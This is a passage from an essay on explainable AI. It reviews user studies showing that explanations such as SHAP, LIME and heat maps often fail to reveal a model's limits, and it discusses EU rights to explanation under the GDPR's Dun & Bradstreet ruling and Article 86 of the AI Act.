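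A simple model can also be useful without explaining the complicated one. Páez describes a checklist that Jongbin Jung and colleagues made for judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. It uses only a defendant's age and past failures to appear in court. On a dataset of 165,000 cases, it did about as well as a large collection of decision trees that could use 64 features. A judge could reasonably use the checklist instead of the larger model. But Jung and colleagues fitted the checklist to the court data, not the larger model's outputs, so it gives the judge no evidence about which of the 64 features that model relies on.

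### Do people notice an explanation's limits?

Páez complains that researchers too rarely test explanations on people. He cites a 2021 survey by Mark Keane and colleagues, who found that only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations included a user study.

Jasper van der Waa and colleagues tested explanations of a system that advised people on managing diabetes. Participants saw the rule behind a piece of advice, a contrasting example, or no explanation. The rules helped people identify the factor that had decided the advice, but didn't help them predict the advice in new situations. The examples helped with neither. Yet both kinds of explanation seemed to persuade people to follow the advice when it was wrong.

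Ahmed Alqaraawi and colleagues found something similar for heat maps in 2020. People learned from the maps about some of the image features that a network responded to, but the maps gave them very little help in predicting the network's answers for new images.

People may not realize how little they have learned from an explanation. Michael Chromik and colleagues studied this in 2021 with 40 participants in supervised sessions and 107 crowd workers online, none of them technical experts. The participants used SHAP values for individual predictions to try to work out how the model behaved in general. Their confidence in their understanding fell once the researchers tested it. Someone who receives an explanation from a bank doesn't normally take a test afterwards, so nothing would correct their confidence.

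People can miss a model's problems even when the explanation contains no distortion. In a series of experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices in New York with the help of a model that computed a weighted sum of two or eight features. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw only the model's predictions. Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output. But seeing the weights made people worse at noticing when a model had made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The weights were the model's real ones, so a more faithful explanation would not have helped.

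Technical training doesn't seem to be enough either. In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues interviewed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 about two widely used tools, including SHAP. Few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed, and many trusted the tools too much. So even some professional users don't understand these explanations the way a physicist understands the gas law.

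In 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues studied the explanations that language models give for their own answers. They asked 308 people factual questions and let them consult a model's answers. People relied more on answers that came with an explanation, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers if the explanation contained inconsistencies or if the model gave sources. These explanations argue for an answer and don't describe how the model produced it, so the study is only indirect evidence about methods like LIME. But it suggests that people can notice a problem when it is visible in the explanation. An unwarranted zero in a LIME explanation usually isn't visible as a problem, because it looks the same as a correct zero.

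Most of these experiments measure whether people can predict a model's behaviour or catch its mistakes. Sullivan's standard also requires users to recognize the explanation's limits. Researchers could test this by showing people a LIME explanation that lists two features and asking whether a third could have changed the decision. The right answer would usually be that they can't tell from the list.

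### What European law requires

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy.

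The court ruled that she could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The law therefore requires some simplification, since even a complete and accurate account would fail if she couldn't follow it. But the word "actually" seems to rule out a surrogate that reaches the same decisions by a different procedure.

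The court also said it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. The statement about £39,000 has this form. However, the court based the right partly on people's need to contest automated decisions, and an applicant who hears only about her income can't contest a deduction for being born abroad. A counterfactual about her birthplace would serve that purpose much better.

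A company may object that a full answer would reveal trade secrets. It then has to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The regulator or court can then compare the explanation with the system, which the applicant usually can't do.

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. In the current text, on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, the right covers people who believe that a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects and rely on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The organization that used the system must explain the system's role and the "main elements of the decision taken". According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness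 count as high-risk.

The Act's wording leaves it less clear when a loan applicant can start relying on this right. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* sets 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, and Article 86 isn't among the listed exceptions, so it already applies. But an amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for classifying such systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. A bank could argue that its system doesn't legally count as high-risk until then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit assessment.

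Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. According to an article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, Article 86 may therefore remain secondary to the GDPR. It could still matter when a human loan officer makes the final decision based on a system's output, because the GDPR right mainly covers decisions made solely by automated means.

For the applicant in the example, the "main elements" would surely include her birthplace. Neither law requires the bank to tell her that staying in her job for two years would probably get her the loan. However useful that advice is, it can't replace the explanation she is entitled to.
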